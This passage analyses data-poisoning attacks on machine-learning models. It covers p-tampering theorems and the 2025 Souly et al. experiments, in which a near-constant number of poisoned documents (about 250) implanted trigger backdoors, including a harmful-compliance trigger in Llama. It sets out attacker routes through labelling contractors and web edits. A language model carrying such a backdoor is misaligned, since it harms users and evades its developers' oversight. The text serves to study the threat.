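The model fits best where chance decides which examples the adversary handles. Suppose a company sends items at random to contractors for labelling, and the adversary has infiltrated one that receives a tenth of them. The company checks the labels, so she has to get them right. But she can carry out p-resetting with p = 0.1 by rejecting items as unclear, because the company drops each rejected item and sends her another.

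Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that adversaries could infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply developers with data for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes a language model's behaviour. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less than that of poisoning public web pages.

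Even this contractor knows less than the theorems assume. She sees only her own items, so she cannot compute a partial average that depends on the items sent to other contractors. This doesn't matter against some learners. For example, the best attack on the rare-example learner is to insert a common example, whatever came before. But if failure depends on whether the number of junk messages is odd, she gains nothing by tampering unless she knows the rest of the data.

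She also needs to know how the company trains its model, and may have to guess the algorithm, the settings and the order of the data. The order matters less if the learner's result doesn't depend on it, as with the mail filters in the earlier examples.

Another natural case, mentioned by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, is a system that retrains daily or weekly on data open to tampering. Here the data do arrive in order, and the adversary may be able to observe the system between updates. If she controls whole days chosen at random, each day's data can count as one block. With 30 days and p = 0.1, one-rejection sampling takes about three training runs, however many examples a day contains. But for each trial she must simulate the data for future days, which is hard if the source changes in ways she can't predict.

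Independence is the easiest assumption to drop. One person may control many examples at once, and web pages often contain text copied from other pages. Repeated rejection sampling keeps its guarantee in both cases, as long as the attacker's control doesn't depend on the examples' content and she can sample the next example given the earlier ones.

Web data fit the p-tampering model less well, because an attacker usually picks the pages she edits. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens (short pieces of text). That would be about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a large public dataset for training language models.

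With such a small share, it matters a great deal whether the attacker can choose which examples to alter. If she controls a random fraction p = 0.0027, she is guaranteed to raise a failure probability μ of 5 percent only to μ^(1−p), or 5.04 percent. If she sees the whole training set first and chooses which examples to alter, she needs at most 0.28 percent of a million examples to raise it to 99 percent for any deterministic learner. A Wikipedia editor falls somewhere between these two cases, because she chooses the articles but doesn't know what else the developers will collect or which pages they will filter out.

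The rule about replacements is also hard to apply to web text. In the realizable classification problems of the earlier sections, it bans every wrong label. But a language model learns to continue text, and a passage seldom has just one correct continuation. Almost any string of characters might appear on some web page, and if the source gives every such string a positive probability, the rule permits nearly everything, including pages of nonsense.

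The last assumption is that p stays fixed as the training set grows. A contractor who handles a tenth of the items still handles a tenth when the company doubles the order. But someone who publishes 250 web pages controls a smaller share as the collection grows, and the guaranteed gain shrinks with that share. Experiments on language models suggest that this attacker's actual gain may shrink much less.

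### How many poisoned documents does a language model need?

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. Earlier studies of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Souly and colleagues instead kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their training sets grew.

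The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common guideline for using computing power efficiently, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data and ran each combination with three random seeds. They designed the backdoor to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

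The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the generated text, which is higher when the text is less predictable. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, they saw no successful attack. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035 percent for the smallest model at its standard amount of data.

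"Near-constant" is an accurate description of these results, although they don't give the exact number of documents needed. That number was between 100 and 250 at every model size, so it could have grown by a factor of up to 2.5. The standard amount of data grew by a factor of about 22 from the smallest model to the largest. If the attacker had needed a fixed share of the data, the number of documents would also have grown by a factor of about 22. If it had grown like √n, as in the attacks with chosen positions, the factor would still have been 4.7.

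In these comparisons, the larger models were also trained on more data. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of the poisoned examples by clean text. Their fine-tuning experiments separate the two effects. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

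Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface produced the same pattern. An attacker who can't inspect the model or run its training code may therefore still succeed, whereas the general p-tampering attacks require running the learner for every decision.

In another set of experiments, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to create a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Poisoning rates between 0.1 and 5 percent gave similar success once the model had processed the same number of poisoned examples. The arrangement of these examples mattered only when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples processed together in training, and the attack then needed more of them. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour.

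The German backdoor weakened slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps on clean data after the poisoning stopped. How fast it weakened depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in, but Souly and colleagues had only three such comparisons and draw no conclusion about the cause.

They also did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic pre-release safety training, and they call the earlier evidence inconclusive. One study found that gibberish backdoors survived later training, but its larger models were trained on less data than usual for their size. Another found that backdoors were more persistent in large models, but those backdoors were not inserted during pretraining. The 2025 results therefore show that a small number of documents can create a backdoor, but not how often one would remain in a finished product.

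### Why the backdoor experiments do not test the theorems

The general theorems guarantee almost no effect for an attack on this scale. For the largest model, the 250 documents make up a fraction p ≈ 0.0000016 of the training tokens. With that p, the guarantee μ^(1−p) would raise a failure probability of 5 percent to about 5.00002 percent. A clean model has practically no chance of responding to a secret trigger with gibberish, so μ is practically zero for this attack, and so is the guaranteed probability afterward.

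The experiments do not contradict this prediction, because the guarantee is only a lower limit on what the best attack can achieve. Suppose a learner fails whenever its training set contains at least 250 examples of a kind that the source can produce but almost never does. An adversary who controls 300 places on average can insert such an example in each and succeed more than 99 percent of the time, whether the training set has a million examples or a billion. Her success against this learner depends on how many examples she controls, regardless of their share of the training set. Language models seem to behave in a similar way with simple backdoors. By contrast, even the best attack on the rare-example learner barely exceeds the guarantee.

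The experiments also don't confirm the theorems. Souly and colleagues let the attacker write any document, while a p-tampering adversary can only use examples the source could have produced. If the source could produce any text, their pretraining runs would come close to p-tampering, because the attacker's documents were placed at random. But they used a fixed number of prepared documents and never chose a replacement in response to the earlier data, so their success is not evidence of how well rejection sampling works.

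An adversary with 250 documents would need 250 trial runs of pretraining to use even the least computationally demanding general attack on the largest model. Souly and colleagues trained nine models of that size in total. The general attacks run in polynomial time, but they require too much computation to be practical on such a model.

A direct test on a small classifier would be feasible. The experimenter would train it many times on honest data to measure μ, then many times under the attack, and compare the failure rates. The 2017 and 2018 papers prove their bounds but report no such experiment, and none seems to have been published.

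The effect is small, so testing for it would take many training sets. An experimenter would need more than 30,000 attacked training sets and as many clean ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise from 0.0476 to 0.0523 that one-rejection sampling causes in the rare-example learner. For repeated rejection sampling, about 2,800 of each would be enough. The theorems already establish what happens when their assumptions hold, so an experiment would be more informative if it relaxed those assumptions, for example by hiding the other contributors' data from the attacker or giving her only an approximate copy of the learner.
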